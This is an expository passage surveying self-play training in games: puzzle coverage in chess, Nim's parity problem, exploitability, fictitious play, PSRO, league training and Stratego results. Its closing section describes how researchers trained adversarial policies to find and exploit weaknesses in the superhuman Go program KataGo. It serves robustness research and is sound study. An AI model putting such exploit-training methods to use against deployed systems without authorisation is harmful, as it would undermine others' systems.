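In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in chess, using puzzles with known answers. Their Penrose set has 53 positions that are hard for chess programs, including fortresses, in which the weaker side holds a draw because the stronger side can't break through. They started some of AlphaZero's training games from the puzzles, again without giving it the solutions, and then tested it with a million visits per position.

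| Where training games started | Tested on | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Usual starting position only | Whole Penrose set | 3.64% |
| Also from every puzzle in the set | Whole Penrose set | 96.23% |
| Also from a random part of the set | The remaining puzzles | 88.24% |
| Also from one Penrose position | A different Penrose position | 11.76% |

The program's score rose to 96% on positions it had practised, which shows that the network could learn them. The 88% is evidence of generalisation, because the program had practised only other puzzles from the same collection. In the last row, practising one position hardly helped with the other. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a failure to generalise outside the training distribution. But the program also practised on far less varied positions in this case, and a wider selection might have helped even with an unfamiliar type of puzzle.

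A second set of puzzles, with solutions several moves long, showed that starting from the right position may not be enough, because a program can start there thousands of times and still learn little if it never tries the winning sequence. Practice from the puzzles raised the share solved from 12% to 76%. Adding positions from the middle of the solutions raised it to 88%, and choosing more moves at random raised it to 94%.

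### Nim and the limits of practice

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing the heap sizes in binary, one under another, shows who is winning. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against best play. Otherwise, the player to move can force a win.

Heaps of 1, 2 and 3, for example, are 01, 10 and 11 in binary. Each column contains two ones, so the player to move is losing. If the heap of 3 were a heap of 2, the right-hand column would contain a single one, and the player to move would win by taking the heap of 1. The rule depends on parity, which is whether the number of ones in each column is odd or even.

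This rule is hard for a neural network to learn. In Go or chess, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a fair guess about who is ahead. In Nim, a single unseen heap can change who is winning, so the visible heaps alone may give no information about the result. A network that has learned part of the rule may therefore predict no better than one that has learned none of it. Training works through small improvements in accuracy, so there is little to guide it towards the full rule.

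In *Impartial Games* (2022, published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards of five, six and seven heaps. The first five heaps started with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the sixth with 11 and the seventh with 13. For each board, they measured how often the program's value estimate had the right sign, positive in winning positions and negative in losing ones.

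| Heaps | Possible positions | Visits per move | Value estimates with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

The figure for five heaps is less impressive than it looks, because a network that predicted a win for every position would also be right 90% of the time. For any choice of the first four heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the last heap gives a losing position. With five heaps, the policy network picked correct moves much more often than a random player did, but with seven there was almost no difference. The seven-heap program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions still rose at first, then levelled off after about 420 rounds of training.

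More games may not help, because self-play depends on search producing better moves than the network alone. With many heaps on the board, the search can't reach the end of the game, so it relies on the network's value estimates. If those estimates are no better than guesses, the moves are too, and the game's result is weak evidence of who was winning earlier. The network then trains on unreliable labels. Zhou and Riis had earlier found that even a modest rate of wrong labels could reduce a network's learning of parity to guesswork.

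Poor coverage may still explain part of the failure. If each round used 100 games, as Zhou and Riis describe, 420 rounds would be 42,000 games. At about 16 moves per game, the average for random play, that is roughly one visit per possible position on the seven-heap board, and many visits were repeats. Zhou and Riis nevertheless conclude that the failure comes from the network's difficulty with parity, and not merely from the distribution of the data or noise in the labels.

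Better labels may help, as exact moves from a solver did in Chomp, which belongs to the same family of games as Nim. Changing the network's input may also help. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a demonstration based on later work by Riis, compares a network that receives only the current position with one that also receives the previous position. The first stays near chance, while the second can learn to play well by restoring the balance that the opponent's move upset. If every column was even before that move, any odd column must come from the one heap that changed. The network can then work out its reply from that heap's old and new sizes, without having to process the whole board.

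Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. On a Nim board with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1, the winning first move is to remove the heap of 2. Each turn then removes exactly one heap, so the first player wins automatically. A program can become a champion at this game by memorising one move, but to be an expert it would have to be able to tell whether any number of remaining heaps is odd or even.

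A program does not need to be an expert if it always starts from the beginning of the game and can control which positions arise. In many games, though, the opponent has enough freedom to lead the program into unfamiliar positions.

In chess, search often corrects the network's mistakes, but not always. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero a position built to work like a small game of Nim. The policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50%, but the search found the right move after a few visits. In a position from a real game against Stockfish, the search failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves even after more than a million visits. A traditional alpha-beta search would normally find such a mate almost at once.

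In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller compared KataGo's moves in Go endgames with those of an exact solver. Starting from one set of winning positions, KataGo beat the solver in 90.8% of games. But more search didn't reliably correct its mistakes. In one problem, nearly all search visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move. In another, KataGo chose a winning move after a short search and a losing one after a longer search, because its estimates for the two moves were nearly equal.

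### Changing the games that the program plays

When the network can learn the missing positions, researchers need a way to get them into the training data without knowing in advance which ones they are. They have tried changing where games start, which moves the search favours, and how many different players take part. None of the methods below was tested against an opponent trained specifically to beat it, so most of the measured gains are in playing strength rather than reliability.

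Versions of Go-Exploit differ in which starting positions they archive. Some store positions from earlier games, while others store positions that the search considered, whether or not a game reached them. At the end of training, the versions scored between 59% and 64% against AlphaZero in Connect Four, and between 64% and 67% in 9×9 Go.

These gains are in strength, and mainly in how fast the program learns. In Go, AlphaZero had almost caught up by the end of training, as measured by games against a fixed reference opponent. Go-Exploit also predicted the results of its own games more accurately. Its average squared error in 9×9 Go was between 0.21 and 0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero. But those test games started from the empty board, so they don't show how well Go-Exploit judged rare positions. Their results also came from the program's own play rather than perfect play.

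It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from coverage. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many per training step. It therefore trained its value estimates on about twice as many separate results, which could have helped even if the positions had been no more varied.

**Regret-guided search control** chooses starting positions that the program seems to have misjudged. Tsai and colleagues, in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, measure how far the program's evaluations were from the final result, starting at position *s*<sub>t</sub>:

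$$R(s_t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\big(V(s_i)-z\big)^2$$

Here *V* is the search's value for the move it chose, *z* is the result and *T* marks the end of the game. If *V* is 0.8 throughout the game, each term is (0.8 + 1)² = 3.24 after a loss and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 after a win. Tsai and colleagues call this quantity regret, which usually means the gap between the best attainable score and the agent's score.

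An extra part of the network ranks the positions from each game, and from the searches made during it, by their likely regret. The highest-ranked position can enter a store of 100, and half of all new games start from a position in this store. The program draws positions in proportion to the tenth power of their regret, so a position with twice the regret of another is about 1,000 times as likely to be chosen. After each replay, the program averages the position's old regret with the new one, and positions it has learned to evaluate gradually drop out.

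Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, the method finished on average 77 Elo points ahead of AlphaZero and 89 ahead of Go-Exploit. It also raised the win rate of a strong 9×9 Go network that had nearly stopped improving from 69.3% to 78.2% against a KataGo network of similar size. Continued training with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit brought no meaningful gain.

There is also some evidence of better reliability, though it comes from a single example. The outcome of one stored position depended on a seki, a formation in Go where neither side can capture the other. The program's win rate from this position against an AlphaZero opponent rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds of training. The improvement carried over to another position with the same structure, where the win rate rose from 47% to 85%.

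The method also misses some mistakes, because it detects one only when the program's evaluation differs from the result of its own game. If neither copy considers a strong reply, the result matches the evaluation, the regret is low, and the position never enters the store.

**Search-contempt** (Joshi, 2025) changes which moves the program plays. Ordinary search gradually shifts its visits towards the opponent's best replies. Search-contempt stops this shift after a few visits, five in the main experiment, and then draws the opponent's replies in proportion to those early visits, even if some of those replies turn out to be bad. The program thus looks far ahead for its own moves but assumes that the opponent doesn't.

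This leads it into positions that the network evaluates wrongly before any search. In one sample game, White moved into a position that the network rated as even, at 0.004, although a deeper search put it at −0.82. Ordinary search preferred a different move, so a program using it would have learned nothing from that position.

In a 100-game match, search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17 against ordinary search with extra random moves, the method AlphaZero uses to generate training games. This lead of about 70 Elo points suggests that search-contempt can produce varied games with less loss of quality. Search-contempt also made Leela about 150 Elo points stronger against people online in odds chess, where one side starts without a piece. Joshi suggests that training on such games could also make programs harder to exploit, but didn't train a network to test this.

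**Diverse teams** spread the training games over several styles of play. Zahavy and colleagues trained one network to play as ten different chess players, with an extra input to select the player. Nine of them earned a bonus when the average positions of their pieces differed from those of the most similar other player. The bonus disappeared once the difference was large enough, so that they would still try to win. The tenth was rewarded only for the result of the game.

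That tenth player was about 30 Elo points stronger than an AlphaZero trained on the same number of games. The lead grew to 50 points when Zahavy and colleagues chose, for each opening, the player with the best results in other games from that opening.

The team also attempted puzzles it hadn't practised, which is closer to a test of reliability. On a set of 200 that chess enthusiasts had collected because they were hard for computers, the fully trained team solved 9% more than its tenth player alone. On the other four sets, the gain was below 2%, and on the Penrose set the result fell slightly, within the margin of error. These figures rely on a rule that picks one player's answer by comparing the results of their searches. The rule often failed to pick the right move when one of the players had found it. If a puzzle counted as solved whenever any player found the answer, the gain on the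 200 hard puzzles was nearly 16%.

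## Exploitability, and which opponents an agent has to train against

Developers can rely on a program's opponent, instead of chosen starting positions, to expose the positions that the program misjudges. People who trust self-play expect this to work because when a copy of the program exploits a weakness, the program loses and training corrects the fault. On this view, training stops changing the copies only when neither can find a weakness to exploit in the other.

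Game theory supports part of this argument. In two-player games, no opponent can exploit a strategy at such a resting point, even one it never met in training. It is much less clear that a neural network reaches that point by training against its latest copy, and researchers have tried several other sets of opponents.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, so each strategy is a best response to the others. Two copies of an agent are therefore in a Nash equilibrium if neither can do better by changing its own play.

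In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its equilibrium score against any opponent. If some opponent could score more against it than the equilibrium opponent does, the equilibrium opponent could gain by switching to that opponent's strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium. A program with such a strategy, playing each side equally often, would at least break even on average against any opponent. This would hold even though its training games differed from the games it met in use, so the third premise of the case against self-play strength would no longer support that case.

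Exploitability is how much a best response wins against a strategy beyond what perfect play by both sides would give. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for an agent that plays π<sub>1</sub> when it goes first and π<sub>2</sub> when it goes second:

$$\text{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}$$

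*J* is the first player's expected score. The first term is the most anyone can score going first against the agent, and the second is the least the agent can score when it goes first. The result of perfect play doesn't appear because it cancels out. An exploitability of zero means that the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, and a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, gaining 0.1 points a game on average. Always playing rock gains nothing on average and always playing scissors loses 0.1, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who chooses each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

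In games with hidden information, an opponent playing the best response knows the agent's strategy but not its cards. In MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), Samuel Sokota, one of Rudolph's co-authors, says the worst-case opponent in poker wouldn't know his hand but "would know how I would behave for any given hand".

Low exploitability is a limited goal because a strategy can be hard to exploit yet fail to take advantage of weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time, which only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that exploitability is also a crude measure in chess and Go. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns,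 because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it learns to win.

### Training against the latest copy

The guarantee applies to the resting point, but nothing so far ensures that training reaches it. Suppose the first version of a program is the player with 40% rock, and each new version is a best response to the one before. The second version always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the fourth always plays rock, so it loses to the second. The second version beats the first on average, and each later version beats its predecessor in every game, so a record of these matches would look like steady progress. But exploitability has risen from 0.1 to 1, the maximum, and the versions keep repeating the same cycle of paper, scissors and rock.

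Smaller steps alone don't fix this. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy gradually, making a move more likely if it led to a better result than expected. Unlike the versions above, a policy trained this way can choose randomly among moves. But Rudolph and colleagues note that such policies generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in zero-sum games rather than settle at an equilibrium.

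Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, trains the learner against an average of all earlier opponents instead of only the latest one. In each round, the learner finds a best response to an opponent who picks one of the earlier strategies at random before the game and sticks to it. In rock-paper-scissors, if the learner starts with rock and changes its move whenever there is a tie for best response, its first seven strategies are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors and rock. The average of its strategies has an exploitability of 1 after the first round, 1/3 after the third and 1/6 after the sixth.

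In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the exploitability of this average tends to zero, but the guarantee covers only the average. Each separate strategy in the example is a single predictable move, so if a developer kept only the last one, the right opponent would beat it in every game.

Deep networks violate several conditions of the proof. Fictitious play needs an exact best response in every round, but a network trained by reinforcement learning provides only the best strategy it found. If the network never tries an unusual winning plan, that plan never enters the average, and later strategies aren't trained to defend against it. Computing the average is also awkward, because developers have to store every old network or train another one to imitate them all.

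The proof also doesn't guarantee convergence in a reasonable time, and with neural networks each round requires solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem. Rudolph and colleagues ran fictitious play with exact best responses on phantom noughts and crosses, in which players can't see each other's moves. After 512 rounds, fictitious play's exploitability was still about 0.10, while the best of the other exact solvers had reached 0.0004.

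Some newer methods also have guarantees. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that improves a strategy directly against its worst-case opponent, and proves that the strategy's exploitability tends to zero. The method doesn't rely on self-play to supply the opponent, but it has to compute the worst case at every step. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that a self-play method converges to a slightly altered equilibrium, in which the players have an added incentive that keeps learning stable. "Best-iterate" means that some policy produced during training gets close to this equilibrium, though not necessarily the last one.

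### When beating the last version means getting better

How much the circles matter depends on the game. Non-transitivity is the case in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write φ(*v*, *w*) for how strongly agent *v* beats agent *w*. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating *f* that settles all results:

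$$\varphi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$$

In a transitive game, the agent with the higher rating wins, so a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones, and self-play makes real progress. In a purely cyclic game, every agent's wins against some opponents cancel out its losses against others, so no agent is better overall than the rest. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

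Their disc game shows what happens when only the cyclic part is present. Each agent is a point on a disc, and the result depends on the angles θ at which the two agents lie:

$$\varphi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1=|v|\,|w|\,\sin(\theta_w-\theta_v)$$

An agent does best by standing 90 degrees behind its opponent, as far from the centre as possible. If each new version takes this position against the previous one, the second version beats the first, the third draws with the first, and the fourth loses to the first. The fifth version is the same as the first. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because they give each agent one number and predict each result from the difference between the two agents' numbers.

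It is hard to tell from experience how cyclic a game is. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems to lose to every worthwhile opponent may be part of a cycle that nobody has fully seen yet.

Czarnecki and colleagues are more optimistic about the games people play. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), they argue that the strategies in most such games form the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is how many strategies at a given skill level beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, where players know enough to have distinct styles but not enough to counter all of them. It narrows towards the tip because very strong players can counter most styles.

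Czarnecki and colleagues consider games whose strategies fall into layers, with every strategy in a higher layer beating every strategy in a lower one. They show that a learner can climb past a layer if it trains against a pool of opponents larger than that layer. A learner that trains against a single copy of itself may keep cycling among strategies in the middle layers. Near the top, even a small pool is enough. They compared this layered structure with sampled strategies in small games and with agents from DeepMind's StarCraft project.

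The weak point of the spinning-top model is its requirement that every strategy in a higher layer beat every strategy in the layers below. A single strategy from a low layer that beats one near the tip breaks this pattern, and samples of sensible play are unlikely to include such a strategy. Researchers later trained one in Go that beats superhuman versions of KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

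### Pools of opponents

The simplest pool contains past copies of the learner. If the rock-paper-scissors program still played against its old paper-playing version, it couldn't return to rock without losing some games. But past copies have only the mistakes and tricks the learner itself has already had, and many of the games are against opponents it beats easily.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, a method that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, choose the mixture of opponents more carefully:

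1. The method starts with a small population of agents, plays every pair against each other and records the average results in a table.
2. It treats the table as a small game in which each player picks one member of the population, and computes the Nash equilibrium of that game. The result is a set of weights.
3. It trains a new agent against opponents drawn according to these weights.
4. It adds the new agent to the population and goes back to the table.

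If the population contains only rock, the new agent is paper. Paper beats rock, so all the weight moves to paper and the next agent is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium weights are a third each, and no new agent can beat that mixture on average. The same agents appeared when each version trained against the last, but here they all stay in the population. With exact best responses, this procedure is the double oracle algorithm, whose exploitability also falls to zero. However, it can take a very large number of rounds, and each round requires training an agent from start to finish.

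Balduzzi and colleagues tested versions of PSRO on Colonel Blotto, a game in which both sides divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Almost any division loses to some other division, so the game is highly non-transitive. Populations trained with PSRO did far better than self-play. Training each new agent against all the earlier ones equally worked about as well as using the equilibrium weights. The best variant trained each agent only against opponents it already beats or draws with, which makes the population more varied.

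DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, also trained in a structured pool. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describe the pool as a league of main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. The main agents, which were the ones DeepMind wanted to use, played against themselves and past members of the league, and more often against those they struggled to beat. A main exploiter trained only to beat the current main agents, so it could specialise in one weakness and be poor at everything else. League exploiters searched for a weakness that the whole league shared. Frozen copies of all these agents joined the pool, and a main agent that had lost to an exploiter kept playing against that exploiter until it learned to beat it.

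DeepMind also ran ablations, which remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. Agents that trained only against their latest copy got almost the same Elo rating as agents that also met past opponents, but they did much worse against the past version that was hardest for them. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating and made the whole league harder to exploit. These results are old and come from one game, with agents that had first learned from human play, but they separate average strength from worst-case strength more clearly than most later work.

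OpenAI Five, a program for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, used a simpler mixture. It played mostly against its current version and otherwise against past versions, which OpenAI sampled more often if they were still hard to beat. The program lost both of its games against professional teams at the 2018 world championship, then beat the reigning champions, OG, in April 2019. OpenAI opened it to the public for four days that month, and it won 99.4% of the games. This was a harder test than a few exhibition matches, because any team could try strange tactics and repeat what worked. But the win rate alone doesn't show whether the losses were isolated upsets or came from a few teams that had found a repeatable way to win.

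### Learning to exploit a finished agent

In a small game, a computer can find the best response to an agent's strategy by going through every possible sequence of moves. Timbers and colleagues put the practical limit near a simplified form of two-player poker with about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. For far larger games, such as Go, they train a best response instead. An agent with a fixed strategy is part of its opponent's environment, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning method can learn to beat it. Their method combines a neural network with tree search, much as AlphaZero does.

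The researchers checked the method on games where the true exploitability is known. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, they tested a player that chooses at random and an agent trained for 100,000 games with a standard reinforcement-learning method. In a version of Texas hold'em, they used simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate by hand.

| Game | Agent | Exploitability per game | Share that the learned opponent won |
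|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 2.37 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained | 2.39 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | 0.78 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained | 0.79 | 97% |
| Texas hold'em | Random | 4.40 | 99% |
| Texas hold'em | Always calls | 1.17 | 69% |

The trained agents were slightly more exploitable than the random ones. Timbers and colleagues hadn't expected this training method to do well by that standard, but the comparison shows that an agent can learn to play without becoming harder to exploit. A match against a strong opponent would not have revealed the full problem. A near-equilibrium player beat the trained Leduc agent by 0.72 a game, less than a third of what a best response wins, because an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit its opponent's particular mistakes.

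The last row of the table shows the main drawback of a learned best response. An opponent who always calls is easy to beat in principle, but the learner made only about two-thirds of the available profit. A learned opponent therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. Any weakness it exploits is real, but a better-trained opponent might find one even when it fails to win.

Timbers and colleagues also trained their own version of AlphaZero, and their method learned to exploit it. Unlike an ordinary opponent, the exploiter could use the AlphaZero network's move probabilities in its search.

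### Self-play with damping

For about a decade, most researchers assumed that games with hidden information need fictitious play, PSRO or something similar. Rudolph and colleagues tested that assumption in the largest comparison of exploitability so far. They wrote fast software to compute exact exploitability in five games: Liar's Dice, and four versions of noughts and crosses and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see the opponent's moves. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information states (situations that a player can tell apart), while earlier studies had mostly measured exact exploitability in games with a few thousand at most.

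They compared three policy-gradient methods in ordinary self-play with four more specialised methods, including neural versions of fictitious play and PSRO. They tried 50 random variations of each method's settings in each game, then reran the five best with ten new random seeds. The total was 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

None of the specialised methods did better than the policy-gradient methods. Neural fictitious play sometimes came close, but PSRO rarely did. In all four board games, PSRO's median exploitability across the 50 settings was at least 0.98, so the right opponent would have beaten it in nearly every game. The policy-gradient methods also beat or tied the specialised methods in direct matches.

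Policy-gradient self-play had a reputation for going round in circles, so its success needs explaining. Rudolph and colleagues start from magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method that Sokota and others introduced in 2023. It chooses each new policy by the rule

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)\;-\;\alpha\,D(\pi,\rho)\;-\;\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{old}})\Big]$$

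where π(*a*) is the probability of move *a*, *q*(*a*) is the move's value, and *D* measures how far apart two policies are. The first term favours moves that score well against the current opponent. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed one, ρ, which usually makes all moves equally likely. The third keeps the new policy close to the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, the first term pushes the learner round the circle while the second pulls it towards the centre, so it spirals inwards instead of circling for ever. In most games the spiral ends at a policy somewhat more random than an equilibrium, so developers reduce α as training goes on.

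Standard policy-gradient methods contain similar terms, including a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a policy is. Popular software libraries set this bonus between 0 and 0.01, but Rudolph and colleagues got the lowest exploitability with values between 0.05 and 0.2. Self-play may have failed in earlier studies because they ran it with too little randomness.

The winners were still quite exploitable. Rudolph and colleagues trained an opponent against their version of magnetic mirror descent, and it won by an average of about 0.14 per game in phantom noughts and crosses and 0.20 in one of the Hex variants. If no games are drawn, a margin of 0.20 means winning six games out of ten. Exact solvers reduce the margin to about 0.001 or below in both games. Rudolph and colleagues also caution that four of their five games are much alike, that they tested only the original version of PSRO,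 and that all the methods seemed to be still improving after 10 million steps. Short training runs most disadvantage methods that train a new agent from scratch in every round.

### Stratego and an opponent who could adapt

Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways and must guess the ranks of the opponent's pieces. Ataraxos, a program that appeared in late 2025, learned the game by self-play with the kind of damping described above. In *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) began training it with a strong pull towards random play and large updates, then reduced both together. When they reduced the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play became predictable, it stopped learning,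 and it was often easy to exploit.

The main test of Ataraxos was a series of 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Its developers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt, gave him time to prepare between games and paid him $100 for each win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. In Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces a side, Niemeijer played 50 games against the program without its search and then 50 against the full program. He lost the first series narrowly and the second by 31 wins to 14, though by then he had seen a lot of how the program set up its pieces.

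These matches come closer to a worst-case test than most, because they gave a strong opponent the means and a reason to look for weaknesses. The record of DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, shows how much such testing matters. DeepNash trained with a method designed to converge to an equilibrium, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third on the Gravon website. Its developers counted 50 of its games there, of which it won 42. Sokota and colleagues point out that its opponents didn't know they were playing a program, or that it would repeat its mistakes, and that most top players had already left the site. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

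Even so, 20 games give a person far less time to search for weaknesses than a learned best response has, since it can practise for millions of games. Sokota and colleagues expected people to take Ataraxos into positions that its own games hadn't covered. To help the network that guesses the hidden pieces generalise to those positions, they used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

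### Two games without a pool

Straka and colleagues asked whether an agent needs to train against a pool of opponents in a large strategy game. They chose Generals.io, an online game in which two players expand across a map, see only the area around their territory and try to capture each other's base. Their agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, playing only against its current version. It then spent two months on the game's public ladder. It topped all ten weekly rankings, won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and beat the strongest human player by 189 games to 67.

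Straka and colleagues put an agent on the ladder whose weights were a moving average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training updates. It beat the latest network by 65 Elo points on average and by 32 near the end of training. They suggest that the averaged network keeps some skill against opponents that the current version no longer meets. Fictitious play uses averaging for a similar reason, but it averages strategies rather than weights, so the convergence proof for fictitious play doesn't cover this method.

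Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, compared training opponents while keeping the learning method and number of training games the same. Big 2 is a card game in which four players try to get rid of their cards first. One version of the agent trained against its current self, another against a mixture that included up to 20 past copies, and a third only against "Smart", a scripted player with sensible fixed rules. Each then played 1,000 games against three copies of each of three scripted players. An average player would win 25%.

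| Opponents in training | Won against random players | Won against greedy players | Won against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current copy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Current and past copies | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against Smart gave the worst results, even in games against Smart. Patwa's explanation is that a predictable opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations, so the learner sees too few others. A learner that trains against past copies of itself spends part of its time on mistakes it has already learned to punish.

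The gap between current and past copies is small, at 2.9 percentage points in the last column. With 1,000 games per test, the standard error of that difference from chance alone is about 2 points. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Current copies also came out ahead with a second learning method, which makes the result somewhat more credible. But training lasted only 320,000 games, on a laptop, and Patwa expects that past copies might make the agent more robust with longer training.

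### Why the results conflict

Balduzzi and colleagues found that populations beat self-play by a wide margin, while Rudolph and colleagues found that self-play easily beat PSRO. Part of the reason is that they tested different kinds of self-play. The self-play that failed in Blotto trained against the latest copy of the agent without any special protection against cycles, whereas the policy-gradient methods that Rudolph and colleagues tested had a carefully tuned incentive to stay unpredictable. The studies also measured different things. A population can cover a cycle by containing an agent for each part of it, but Rudolph and colleagues measured the strategy a method could produce within a fixed budget, and PSRO uses much of that budget to restart training.

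The disagreement between AlphaStar and the Generals.io agent is harder to resolve. StarCraft may have longer cycles and so need a pool that Generals.io doesn't, or better tuning may have made the pool unnecessary. But the Generals.io results measure strength against ladder players, and on that measure there was also little difference in AlphaStar's ablations between pure self-play and a mixture with past opponents. The large difference was against the least favourable opponent, which a ladder measures only if some player finds the agent's weakness and keeps using it.

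The proof that an equilibrium strategy is safe assumes one opponent whose losses are the agent's gains, but Big 2 has four players. Two of the agent's three opponents can hurt it by changing their play together, even if neither intends to, so fictitious play and PSRO lose this safety guarantee. Games in which players share a goal are difficult for another reason, since the right move can depend on which convention a partner follows.

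The studies agree more closely on randomness. Without an entropy bonus, Patwa's agent often put more than 90% of its probability on one move, even on the first trick, where several moves are reasonable. A bonus of 0.05 raised its win rate against Smart from 37.1% to 43.5%, a bigger gain than from any choice of opponents in the table. Rudolph and colleagues found that the size of the entropy bonus had a large effect on exploitability, and Sokota and colleagues found that agents that played Stratego predictably were also easy to exploit. In games with hidden information, a policy that varies its moves is harder to exploit, and in self-play it also trains against a wider range of replies. Randomness can help much less in Go or chess, where nothing is hidden and a deterministic strategy can be optimal. If a program misjudges a type of position in these games, it has to learn to play it correctly,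 because being unpredictable won't protect it.

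## How a weak strategy beats superhuman Go programs

AlphaGo won the first three games of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and lost the fourth. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that the loss would help his team identify weaknesses in the program (Fortune, 2016). Lee then lost the fifth game, so the match didn't show whether he had found a weakness that others could exploit or had played one brilliant game.

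A more systematic way to look for weaknesses is to train an agent to find them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial Policies* with simulated robots that wrestled each other or tried to kick a ball past a goalkeeper. They kept one robot's policy fixed and trained another to beat it. The second robot often won with movements that looked random and uncoordinated but made the first one fail. An agent trained only to beat one fixed opponent, using legal moves, is called an adversarial policy, and its opponent is called the victim.

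Those victims were not experts, and an attacker could often beat them by causing small changes in how they moved. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether a program that plays better than any human still has such weaknesses. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it was far above human level and had learned a game in which the opponent is always looking for mistakes.

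### Training an opponent for one victim

KataGo learns from games between copies of itself. Wang and colleagues replaced one copy with a new agent, the adversary, and froze the other so that KataGo could not adapt. They call this victim-play. The adversary learns only from positions in which it has to move, because training on KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

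The adversary uses a tree search like AlphaZero's, but it samples KataGo's replies from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict the opponent's replies because both players have the same network. For its own moves, the adversary uses AlphaZero's usual formula, except that the averages and visit counts leave out unfinished positions in which KataGo is to move.

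Suppose the adversary considers a move that has one good reply, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 2%. An ordinary search would shift its visits to the good reply and reject the move. The adversary's search tries that reply in only about one simulation in 50, so the move keeps a high average value if KataGo's other replies lose. The adversary can therefore plan to exploit mistakes that KataGo is likely to make.

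These predictions are nearly exact when KataGo plays without search, but less accurate when it searches, because search makes it play better. A more accurate version of the method runs KataGo's whole search at each of its turns in the tree. This multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with the less accurate version.

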